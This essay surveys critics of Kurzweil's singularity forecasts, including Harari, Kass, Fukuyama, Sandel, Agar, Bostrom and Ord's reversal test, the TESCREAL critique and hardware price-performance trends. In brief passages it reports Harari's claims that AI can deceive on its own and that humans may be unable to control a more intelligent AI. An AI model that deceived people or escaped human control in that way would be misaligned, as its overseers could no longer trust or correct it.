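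Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. A spokesperson for the company told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products.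 Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

None of the three men is a Dataist, judging by what they said that month. Amodei's reply directly denies Dataism, because he says that processing data better does not give anyone the right to rule. But Harari expected machines to take over one task after another, without rulers ever announcing a handover. His loan example shows how hard it is to keep Amodei's two categories apart, since the bank sees deciding on a loan as a task, while the person turned down sees it as an exercise of power by something that nobody can question.

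Mills reports that supporters of handing decisions over to AI often point to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer. This argument works where everyone agrees on what a good result is, and nearly everyone wants fewer crashes. But people disagree about how to share out an economy because they want different things. An AI that distributed resources would be governing, however well it did so, and no record of accuracy could show that it had chosen the right aim.

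### Biological castes and the useless class

Harari's warning about inequality also starts from medicine. In 2015, he discussed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman why medical advances spread so widely in the twentieth century. Healing is egalitarian, Harari argued, because doctors try to bring everyone up to a norm of health. Upgrading has no norm, so there is always a further upgrade to buy. States also had a reason to keep the masses healthy, he said, since they needed millions of soldiers and factory workers. If machines take over the fighting and the work, that reason disappears, and the rich may become biologically different from everyone else. Steyn (2021), in *Uploading inequality*, quotes him warning on American television of "real biological inequality" for the first time in history.

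Harari calls the people left over the useless class, who would be unemployable as well as unemployed. A robot hunter-gatherer would be very hard to build, but a taxi driver or a cardiologist does one narrow thing, and a machine only has to do that thing better to replace them. Harari guesses that the useless class will have enough food and will fill their time with drugs and computer games.

The two predictions support each other. People who cannot afford upgrades become useless, and a state with no use for them has less reason to pay for their upgrades.

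Harari's evidence on jobs is weaker than his argument. He relies on a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which rated 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk from computers, and he turns its scores into dated forecasts, such as a 99 per cent probability that telemarketers will lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033. But Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines could potentially do, over an unspecified period of perhaps a decade or two. Reviewers also overestimated the pace of change. O'Connell (2016), in *Superhuman after all*, finished reading the book on the day that Uber began, as he put it, to phase out its human drivers with a trial in Pittsburgh. Uber sold its self-driving division four years later. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, so Harari was right about the direction, but a useless class has been slower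 to form than the book suggests.

The claim that states look after only useful people also has clear exceptions. The United States set up Medicare in 1965 for people over 65, most of whom had retired and all of whom were too old to be soldiers. Pensioners get expensive treatment largely because they vote. Harari would answer that the masses won their political power when armies and factories needed them and may lose it again. He told Kahneman that the age of mass armies was over, but Russia and Ukraine have since fielded hundreds of thousands of soldiers, many of them in trenches, though drones now cause many of the deaths.

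Kurzweil answers fears about unequal access by pointing to mobile phones. Afflictor's *Nanobots Will Be Available To Everyone* quotes him telling CNNMoney that only the rich have new technologies "at a point in time when they don't work". In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014), an exchange of letters with the Australian public health academic Joseph Ting, he estimated that the price of all information technology falls by about 50 per cent a year. He noted that the world then had six billion mobile phones, about a billion of them smartphones.

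This is plainly right for phones. Motorola's first handheld model cost almost $4,000 in 1984. At Kurzweil's rate, a treatment that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. But if the price fell by only 5 per cent a year, the same drop would take 135 years.

Medicines have not fallen in price the way phones have. Novartis priced Zolgensma, a single-dose gene therapy for a fatal muscle-wasting disease of infants, at about $2.1 million when it went on sale in the United States in 2019. The company has to recover its costs from few patients, and no competitor can undercut the price while a patent lasts.

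Some medicines do become cheap quickly. A year's supply of the drugs that control HIV cost more than $10,000 in 2000, and in 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered it for about $350. This supports Kurzweil's conclusion but not his explanation, since the price fell because of generic competition and political pressure, not a law of technology. It also fell too late for the millions of Africans who died of AIDS after effective treatment existed but before it reached them. TsviBT (2026), in *What potent consumer technologies have long remained inaccessible?*, expects technologies for choosing or altering children's genes to become much cheaper after a decade or two, and asks for counterexamples.

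Even a short delay could matter a lot if Kurzweil is right about the pace of improvement. If enhancements double in power every year, people who get them three years late are always eight times behind, and people who get them ten years late are always a thousand times behind. Ting made a simpler version of this point in his reply when he said that cheap phones had spread through Africa but the gap in quality between them and the latest iPhone remained. That gap does little harm because a poor phone can still call a good one, but a gap between minds competing for the same job would do more harm.

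Rich Americans already live much longer than poor Americans. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues matched tax and death records and found in 2016 that the richest 1 per cent of men could expect to live 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1 per cent. For women the difference was 10.1 years. The gap between rich and poor also widened between 2001 and 2014, as men in the top 5 per cent of incomes gained 2.3 years of life expectancy and men in the bottom 5 per cent gained 0.3.

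These figures fit Harari's fear, but not quite the mechanism he describes. Some people are poor because they are ill, and Chetty's team found that the life expectancy of the poor varied from place to place more with smoking and obesity than with access to medical care. Expensive treatment therefore does not explain most of the gap, and making it cheap would not close the gap. The gap is also not one between castes, which would require upgrades that parents could buy and pass on. Harari presented castes as a possibility that people should take seriously, which is fair on this evidence.

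### From upgraded humans to AI

In *Homo Deus*, Harari wrote that *Homo sapiens* would probably upgrade itself "step by step, merging with robots and computers in the process", and that robots would not exterminate it. This merger resembles the one Kurzweil predicts. Since then, Harari has worried less about upgraded people and more about AI itself.

*Nexus* (2024), Harari's history of information networks, attacks what he calls the naive view of information, that more information brings people closer to truth and so to wisdom. Printing, for example, spread manuals for hunting witches as well as science. He counts Kurzweil among the optimists about AI but grants that Kurzweil discusses its dangers at length. Harari argues that a society's safety depends on institutions that can find and correct its mistakes, such as courts, a free press and science.

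At Davos in January 2026, Harari argued that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can learn, decide and lie by itself. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* summarises the talk, in which he also asked whether countries would recognise AIs as legal persons able to own property and go to court. He had raised legal personhood for AIs as a curiosity in *Homo Deus*, noting that imaginary gods once owned much of Sumer. By September he was saying that the world might cross critical thresholds by 2028, according to El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026).

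He was blunter in London that October. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he says there is no known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. (Politicians have often controlled scientists cleverer than themselves, though the difference was small and both were human.) He wants people to use existing AI in medicine and transport rather than join a race towards superintelligence that he calls "almost religious". Castro quotes him on a less dramatic danger, that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, which would put everyone in the loan applicant's position.

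### Is Harari a promoter of transhumanism?

Some critics class Harari with the people he describes. Salvo's *Technocrats & Misanthropes* groups him with the technocrats of its title and attributes to him the belief that AI and bioengineering will supplant humans and make most of our lives redundant.

Readers get this impression partly because Harari often states a view he is describing as if it were his own. "Death is a crime against humanity," he writes in the extract on death, and we ought to wage "total war" against it. He is spelling out what he thinks modern culture's worship of life implies, but anyone who reads the sentence alone will think he is calling for that war himself. He can also be oddly neutral. When the Noema interviewer suggested that a technological success which destroyed human autonomy and dignity would really be a failure, Harari called that "an open question" and added,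 "But maybe not."

Still, the text does not support the charge that Harari promotes the future he predicts. In the same extract, he calls hopes of eternal youth premature, predicts bitter political conflict over who gets treatment, and sums up Silicon Valley's priorities as "equality is out—immortality is in". In the Noema interview he says, "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good." He also hopes in the book that discussing his prediction will help to prove it wrong, which a promoter would not do.

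A lesser criticism of Harari is fair. *Homo Deus* makes the project sound close to unstoppable, describing a war on death that "seems to be inevitable" and that nobody knows how to stop. This is hard to reconcile with his hope that readers will choose differently, and it may have helped the enthusiasts. In 2026 he is telling audiences that people are still in control and can stay in control if they make the right decisions.

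## Critics who call enhancement unwise or the singularity a faith

Harari warns about what upgrading humans could do to society, but he does not argue that a longer or more intelligent life would be bad for the person living it. Some philosophers do argue this, even assuming that the technology is safe and works. Other critics set aside the value of enhancement and call the singularity a religious hope, or an ideology, presented as a forecast.

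### Death, equal rights and gifts

Leon Kass, a doctor and philosopher who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, defends mortality. In his essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), he argues that people take life seriously because their time is short. Someone with perhaps forty working years has to choose a trade, a partner or a cause, but could put off every choice if life had no end in sight. Kass also doubts that more years of the same activities would add much, and asks whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing a quarter more games. He thinks some virtues depend on mortality, since an immortal being could not give its life for anything.

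Bozzaro (2022), in *Medical technologies, time, and the good life*, applies the argument to rich consumer societies. People there have far more options than one life can hold, she argues, so they suffer from the passing of time and turn to egg freezing or anti-ageing treatments for relief. She thinks these attempts fail, and that knowing one's time is finite can be a condition of living well.

These arguments are strongest against literal immortality, which Kurzweil does not promise. People could still die in accidents, which would keep some of Kass's deadline in place. It also doesn't follow from his argument that the right deadline is about eighty years rather than forty or 150.

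Biologists who study ageing have another answer. Gems (2011), in *Tragedy and delight*, points out that treatments that slow ageing in laboratory animals both delay a broad range of diseases and lengthen life. If the same holds for people, nobody can have the extra health without the extra years. Gems thinks preventing so much suffering matters far more than unease about long lives, so he argues that we should accept the extra years as a side effect. He admits that this reasoning has no stopping point, because people would still get cancer and dementia later, and that would always be a reason to slow ageing further. Gems grants that Kass's image of biomedical research as a runaway train is unsettling, but he does not think it is a reason to stop.

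Kass also fears, more broadly, that mastering our own nature would leave mankind "utterly enfeebled". He cites *Brave New World*, the novel by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous in which people live in drugged contentment. Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that these people are not enhanced. Their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them, which is the opposite of what transhumanists propose.

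Francis Fukuyama objects to enhancement on political grounds. Liberal democracies give everyone equal rights although people differ greatly in strength, talent and intelligence. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that this equality rests on the belief that all humans share some essential quality, which he calls Factor X. If some people re-engineer themselves to be much more capable, that belief loses its basis, and those left behind may lose their equal status.

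Bostrom answers that dignity can mean either moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence of character. He sees no reason why a posthuman could not have both. He also does not think respect is in fixed supply. Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it from anyone else. As for violence, he argues that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could in principle gang up and kill the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions hold society together.

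This answers the fear that we would have no respect left for posthumans, but Fukuyama's harder question is whether posthumans would respect us. Being tall gives people very little power over short people, whereas a mind a million times more capable than ours would have a great deal of power over us. Bostrom expects a continuum of differently enhanced people, with no clear line dividing them into two camps. That is plausible if enhancement comes gradually, but less so if people gain thousands of times their natural capacity when they first connect to the cloud, as Kurzweil expects. Bostrom does say that anyone who wants to create a being able to take over the planet must first make sure it is humane.

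Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the attitude behind enhancement. In *The Case against Perfection* (2004), he argues that talents are partly gifts, and that the drive to master them spoils our appreciation of what we did not make. He says good parents accept children whose qualities they did not choose, which he calls being open to the unbidden. He also worries that enhancement would weaken solidarity. People share the cost of illness through insurance because nobody knows who will fall ill, and Sandel argues that successful people likewise have a reason to share their wealth if they see their talents as luck. If everyone's talents were chosen, he argues, the successful would think they deserved everything they had.

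Bostrom's general reply to praise of nature's gifts is that they include cancer, malaria and dementia. This has less force against Sandel, who accepts medicine that treats disease. A better reply is that choosing talents would not eliminate luck. A child whose parents could afford good genes and chose them wisely would be just as lucky as one born gifted today, though the child might more easily forget that luck was involved.

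### Agar's case against Kurzweil

The philosopher Nicholas Agar is a more awkward opponent for transhumanists because he agrees with much of what they want. He defended parents' right to enhance their children in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), but turned against what he calls radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010). His summary of that book, *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), defines radical enhancement as raising human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". According to Blackford's *Destiny and Desire* (2021), Agar's benchmarks are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years. Agar accepts enhancement up to about those levels but not far beyond them.

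Agar's book criticizes four advocates of enhancement in turn. As Bronstein (2010) explains in *Book review*, Kurzweil appears as "the technologist", alongside Aubrey de Grey, Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes. Agar's central claim against all of them is that human art, relationships and morality are valuable from a human point of view, and that we have no evidence that posthumans would share it. He also argues that the enhancers must show that their good outcomes are very probable, not merely possible.

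Agar illustrates the claim with the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with "pod people" who have no emotions and want only to convert everyone else. The pod people are content and glad they were changed. Agar thinks it would still be a mistake for a human to become one, because a person has to decide by what they care about now. The gladness they would feel afterward as a pod person is no reason to agree.

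In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies (2017) describes how Agar applies this to marriage. If one partner's intelligence is radically enhanced, the couple's shared interests may become too simple for that partner to enjoy, and the relationship may resemble one between an adult and a child. If both are enhanced, they may develop different interests. Each might then find a better partner, but most people who love someone do not regard that as a good reason to be enhanced.

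Davies thinks Agar's argument works better without the appeal to the human species. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, although ruthless capitalists are human too. Her reason to resist the change comes from her own values. This makes the argument more plausible but narrower, since it doesn't apply to people who would give up their present attachments for a greater mind. Davies concludes that Agar's worry has some force against radical cognitive enhancement but not against radical life extension. That seems right, because a person who stopped ageing at forty would still have the same mind and the same spouse the next day.

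The objection therefore applies to Kurzweil's 2045 prediction but largely not to his 2032 prediction. He has given little reason to think that a mostly digital mind would still care about its old friends.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord give a good reply in a joint article. Children's minds grow enormously and their interests change almost completely, yet nobody thinks it bad for them to grow up. Agar can answer that children, unlike married adults, have not yet made commitments that such changes would destroy. But adults also change a great deal over fifty years, often happily. Blackford suggests that our present values already include some openness to changing them, which is how we cope with decisions such as having children. He still recommends going step by step, because nothing in ordinary life is as drastic as radical enhancement.

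But going step by step is also risky, because each step would change the values people use to judge the next one. A long enough series of welcome changes could end with something nobody at the start would have chosen. Kurzweil's reassurance that each step will seem harmless does not address this risk.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. One of their examples is a survey of California electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and others with a cheaper, much less reliable one. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had and 5.7 per cent chose what the other group had. Of those with the unreliable supply, the figures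 were 58.3 and 5.8 per cent.

Bostrom and Ord test whether the same bias affects views on enhancement by reversing the proposal. If someone thinks that safely raising everyone's intelligence would make the world worse, they should consider whether safely lowering it would make the world better. Almost nobody thinks it would. The objector must then believe that any small change in average intelligence, up or down, would do harm. Intelligence could have settled at many levels, and few of them would be better than all the levels close to them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were one of those few, so the objector should explain why they think it is.

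Bostrom and Ord apply the test to Kass's council. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that a very long life might lose some of its worth. It then asked whether medicine had already gone too far, and answered that it "would not favor rolling back the average lifespan". It also denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but it gave no argument for why both shorter and longer lives should be worse.

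Sometimes an objector can supply the explanation. The human heart has probably evolved to be close to the best size for the body, so a larger or smaller one would do harm. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace clothes, cars and doorways. Bostrom and Ord argue that explanations of this kind fail for intelligence. Our brains evolved for a life without reading or mathematics, when food was scarce. People would also have to adjust to higher intelligence only once, while the benefits would last.

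Bostrom and Ord add a second thought experiment for people who still worry about such costs. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply. Nobody can remove it, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the loss. Surely people should take it. Many years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone who had the therapy will become more intelligent than people were before the accident. If it would be absurd to poison the water to prevent this, then it is good for them to end up enhanced. Giving the therapy to a healthy population would have much the same result, so they conclude that doing so would be good too.

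The test moves the burden of proof to people who oppose change in both directions, but it does not prove them wrong. It does not apply to someone who would welcome the reverse change. Bostrom and Ord concede that Sandel may pass, because he seems to think parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. They also set aside moral rules that hold whatever the consequences. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise and that they overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof.

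The test's most important limit here is that it is less conclusive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote. If a life of 80 years is better than one of 70, and nothing special happens at 80, then a life of 90 years is probably better still. But we can't infer anything from this about a life of 1,000 years, because the value could rise until 150 and fall after that. The test is therefore a strong argument for the moderate enhancement that Agar already accepts and a weak one for the millionfold increase that Kurzweil predicts.

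The test also has trouble with attachment. In a well-known experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered to exchange it for the other. About 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord do not count this as clear evidence of bias, because the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which is not a mistake. Agar's married couple similarly prefer each other to better partners they have not met, and nobody would call that an error of reasoning. Bostrom and Ord can reply that they were asking what would be best overall, not what a particular person has reason to want. But each person who considers merging with a machine will also have to decide what they themselves have reason to want.

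### The singularity as religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison between these ideas and religious belief in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt like strangers in a world divided between good and evil, and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil, where the conflict is between intelligence and the limits of the body, and machines eventually provide a new world and better bodies. Kurzweil makes the comparison easier by calling evolution a spiritual process and hoping to bring back his dead father.

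In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), John Gray describes how Leonid Krasin, a Bolshevik engineer who believed that science would one day raise the dead, tried to preserve Lenin's corpse by freezing it, but it decayed anyway. Gray places Kurzweil in the same tradition of people who lost their faith in an afterlife and looked to science for one.

In *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*, Wiesing (2025) explains why predicted dates are attractive. A human life is very short compared with the history of the world, and most people find this painful. Someone who believes that a new stage of history is about to begin can hope to live through the change, or even help bring it about. Many early Christians expected the Last Judgement in their own lifetimes, and Wiesing sees the same hope in Kurzweil and de Grey. When Steve Jobs had cancer, he thought he would be either one of the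 first to survive it through genome sequencing or one of the last to die of it. The promised dates for defeating cancer have included 1976, 2015, 2020 and 2026.

Other critics focus more on who benefits from the belief. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker, who also disputes Kurzweil's chart of evolutionary milestones, describes an ideology of technological salvation. He argues that it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, which suits the billionaires who sell the technology, and that it promises them an escape from death.

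The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres make a broader charge. In a 2024 paper, they argue that the race to build AGI grew out of a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL, and that these beliefs grew out of Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper on its website in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined it while Torres was curating a series of articles on eugenics. Cosmists envision humanity spreading through space and taking new forms. Rationalists here are members of a community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning, effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great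 weight to the far future.

History partly supports the critics. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But the eugenicists of his time wanted to improve the population and often used force. Bostrom wants individuals and parents to choose for themselves, and he calls the coercive programmes thoroughly discredited. Huxley's role in both movements does not settle whether present-day transhumanism is wrong.

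Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label picks out assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both expect AI to shape the whole future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about almost everything but take elections for granted. But Brennan argues that it is a mistake to treat everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. The acronym misdescribes Max More, for example, who wants to become posthuman but doubts Kurzweil's forecast.

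Torres has also called TESCREALism a secular religion that promises a heaven on earth. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so.

A claim that resembles religion may still be true. As Bostrom notes in *The Future of Humanity*, the fate of our species was traditionally a subject for theology, so almost any large claim about it will sound religious. In 1700, a promise to rid the world of smallpox would have sounded like a prophecy, but doctors eradicated the disease in the 1970s. The comparison with religion can still help explain why people believe a forecast more firmly than their evidence allows. If it does, we should give their confidence less weight and look at the evidence directly.

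### Do forecasters place salvation within their own lifetimes?

If hope of escaping death determines the forecasts, the predicted dates should fall within the forecasters' own lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted mind uploading and found in 1993 that each expected it around their own seventieth birthday. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine generalised this, on anecdotal evidence, into the Maes-Garreau law, named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just inside the lifetime of the person making them.

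Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the idea on a much larger collection of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. The forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 of these predictions. For those, he and Sotala measured the gap between the forecaster's expected death and the predicted arrival of AI.

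Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that ten-year window by chance. The Maes-Garreau law would require a much larger cluster, and Armstrong and Sotala rejected it.

Armstrong and Sotala found a different pattern, in which 21 of 62 expert predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed were distributed similarly. A date twenty years away is close enough to make the work seem important, but the forecaster may have retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster among experts weak evidence, but conclude that experts did no better than anyone else.

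The study does not rule out wishful thinking by some forecasters. Maes's colleagues were predicting a technology that would save them personally, whereas human-level AI need not save anyone. But a 45-year-old who expects AI in twenty years also expects to see it, so the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found could still reflect a vaguer hope of living long enough.

Kurzweil fits the law better than most. When he published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 he was 57, and an average American man of that age could expect to live about 23 more years, until 2028. He predicted human-level AI for 2029. His date for the singularity, 2045, is well beyond that life expectancy, and unlike many forecasters he has not moved either date as he has aged. One match could easily be chance, but the prediction that matters most for his survival is longevity escape velocity, which he expects by about 2032. An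 average American man of 78, his age now, can expect to live about nine more years, until 2035.

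## Is technological progress accelerating as Kurzweil says?

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. The most modest is that computing gets cheaper exponentially, which has held up well. A stronger claim is that the rate of improvement itself keeps rising, which would make the growth double exponential, but the evidence since 2001 goes against this. The most ambitious claim is that technology as a whole follows the same pattern. Most of the evidence goes against that too, and the main exception is AI research, which has recently sped up.

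### What $1,000 of computing buys

On the curve Kurzweil published in 2001, $1,000 buys 1.1 × 10^17 calculations per second in 2026, and the figure doubles every ten and a half months. The curve counts simple neural-network calculations, which need little precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) rates chips on 32-bit arithmetic, which uses 32 binary digits for each number, but notes that AI training now usually uses faster, less precise arithmetic. Eight-bit arithmetic is therefore a fairer basis for comparing real chips with Kurzweil's curve.

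According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Google's TPU v6e offers the best value available, at 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar. Bit-operations are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed. At that rate, $1,000 buys 4.5 × 10^14 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about 1/240 of the figure on Kurzweil's curve.

Other ways of counting do not close the gap. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 helps Kurzweil by a factor of nearly two, but chip makers count each connection in a neural network as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which roughly cancels the adjustment. Buyers also need a server for the chip, a cost that Epoch AI includes in some of its other comparisons. Most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose chips are worse value because its profit margins are high. Even if every bit-operation counted as a full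 calculation, the Google chip would fall short by a factor of 30.

For $1,000 you can now buy about 4.5 × 10^14 calculations per second, still less than a twentieth of the 10^16 that Kurzweil takes to equal one brain. His curve for computing power per $1,000 passed 4.5 × 10^14 in 2018, so hardware is about eight years behind it.

Hardware fell behind because price-performance has been doubling more slowly than Kurzweil expected. By his own recent figures, reported in The Spectator's review of his 2024 book, a dollar bought around 12 million computations per second in 2005 and buys about 48 billion now. That is twelve doublings in nineteen years, or one every nineteen months. In recent talks he has cited a Google computer that reaches 130 billion, which brings the doubling time close to the sixteen months he now gives.

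Other measurements show slower growth still. Epoch AI compares two Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the recent GB300. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much after inflation but does roughly 200 times as much work. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold in nine years, doubling every 21 months. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) implies a doubling every 32 months. AI Impacts found a doubling time of 3.7 years near the best-value end of the market, in data up to early 2017.

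| Source | What it covers | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 curve | Forecast for 2026 | 10.5 months |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | His own list of computers | 16 months |
| Epoch AI | P100 to GB300, 2016 to 2025 | 21 months |
| Rahman | AI hardware, to 2024 | 32 months |
| AI Impacts | Best-value hardware, to 2017 | 44 months |

The measurements differ partly because they weight precision differently. Epoch AI's figure of 37 gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers. If we count all operations equally, the GB300 gains another factor of four, because it runs fastest on 4-bit numbers and the P100 on 16-bit ones. The doubling time then falls to about fifteen months. Kurzweil would probably choose this comparison, and it supports his current figure, but engineers cannot keep shortening numbers to gain speed, because 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice more.

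All of these trends are exponential, and a technology that doubles in value every two years for decades is extraordinary. But none of them shows the doubling time continuing to shorten, as it steadily did in Kurzweil's twentieth-century data. Energy efficiency shows the slowdown more directly. AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines* reports that performance per watt probably doubled every 1.5 years from 1945 to 2000, but only every 2.5 years by 2015.

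The blog post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* still defends the double exponential. It argues that recent doubling times of two or three years are a poor guide to the future, because Kurzweil's trend has continued "essentially unabated" from 1900 to 2023. The trend does still look good on his chart, but the curve has risen by 22 powers of ten since 1900, so a 240-fold shortfall takes up only about a tenth of its height. A date predicted from the trend can therefore be eight years out even if the trend looks almost perfect over a century.

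Kurzweil has a better defence in software. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), researchers at MIT and elsewhere collected the prices of running AI models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, as better algorithms and competition between companies added to the gains from hardware. At that rate the price halved every four or five months, much faster than on the 2001 curve. But these prices go back only a few years, so they cannot show that a century-long trend is speeding up. The study also found that much of the improvement in the best scores came from models that cost more to run.

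### Milestones as seen from the present

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration outside computing is his chart of milestones from fifteen lists, in which the wait for the next milestone shrinks steadily towards the present. Part of this pattern is built into the chart, because long waits can appear only among the older events. If an event happened 1,000 years ago, the next one must have happened since then, so the wait was at most 1,000 years. For an event ten years ago, the wait was at most ten years.

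Short waits could still appear between ancient events if authors listed many of them close together, but authors rarely do. Suppose that important inventions had come at a steady rate for 1,000 years. A historian lists ten from the last decade, ten from the 90 years before that, and ten from the 900 years before that. The average waits between listed inventions are one year, nine years and 90 years. On Kurzweil's axes, these points would lie close to a straight line, even though the rate of invention had not changed.

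Historians have good reasons to choose events this way. They have better records of recent events, their readers care more about them, and nobody yet knows which will matter. Kurzweil's chart lists the personal computer and the World Wide Web as separate milestones. A historian in the year 5000 might treat them as one event, as we do with the invention of farming, which took thousands of years.

Kurzweil combined fifteen lists to show that he had not picked the events to suit his theory. Combining lists averages out the quirks of particular authors but not a bias they share, and all of them were looking back from roughly the same date. A similar chart drawn in 1900, crowded with railways, telegraphs and telephones at the recent end, would have seemed to converge on 1900.

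Some of the acceleration is real. Stone handaxes changed little for about a million years, and more research would not uncover inventions from that period comparable to the steam engine. The chart is reasonable evidence that people now invent things faster than their distant ancestors did, but very weak evidence about whether the pace has risen since, say, 1950.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had assembled many of the lists for his own 2002 paper, drew a different conclusion from them. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important and that shorter gaps between them meant faster change. He then fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve, the S-curve that Kurzweil uses for single technologies. A logistic curve starts almost exactly like an exponential. At a tenth of its ceiling it is only a tenth below the matching exponential, but at half its ceiling it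 is half as high as the exponential, and after that its growth slows.

Modis found that the logistic curve fitted well and that the world was near the curve's midpoint in the 1990s, when change was fastest. Under exponential growth, the next milestone would come before 2010 and others would follow ever more quickly, whereas under logistic growth it would come in the 2030s and later ones would be further apart.

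Modis's alternative has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart because it depends on the same lists of milestones. If authors crowd milestones into the recent past, any curve fitted to them will make that period look like a time of exceptional change. But Modis does show that someone can accept all of Kurzweil's milestones and still forecast a slowdown.

### Acceleration in the economy

Economists' productivity data do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. If technology as a whole were accelerating, output per hour of work should be growing faster and faster. In the United States and other rich countries, it has instead grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the decades before, apart from a burst around 2000.

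The economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), argued in *Singularity draft review* that people who work with computers experience rapid progress that hardly exists elsewhere. He could download shelves of books in minutes, but Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him in Australia by post, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. A reader replied that the law caused the delay, since a local publisher or a legal download would have got the book to him much sooner. Quiggin also pointed out that the average American was spending more time in the car than a generation earlier.

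Quiggin took Moore's law seriously and asked what would happen to the rest of the economy if computing kept getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more of something people buy when its price falls. If computers mostly do the same tasks at lower cost, people will spend less and less on them, and growth will depend on everything that computers have not improved. If computers keep taking over new tasks, computing will become a larger share of the economy, and economic growth will approach the rate of Moore's law. Computers had already taken over communications, where Quiggin estimated that technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990, once messages became digital.

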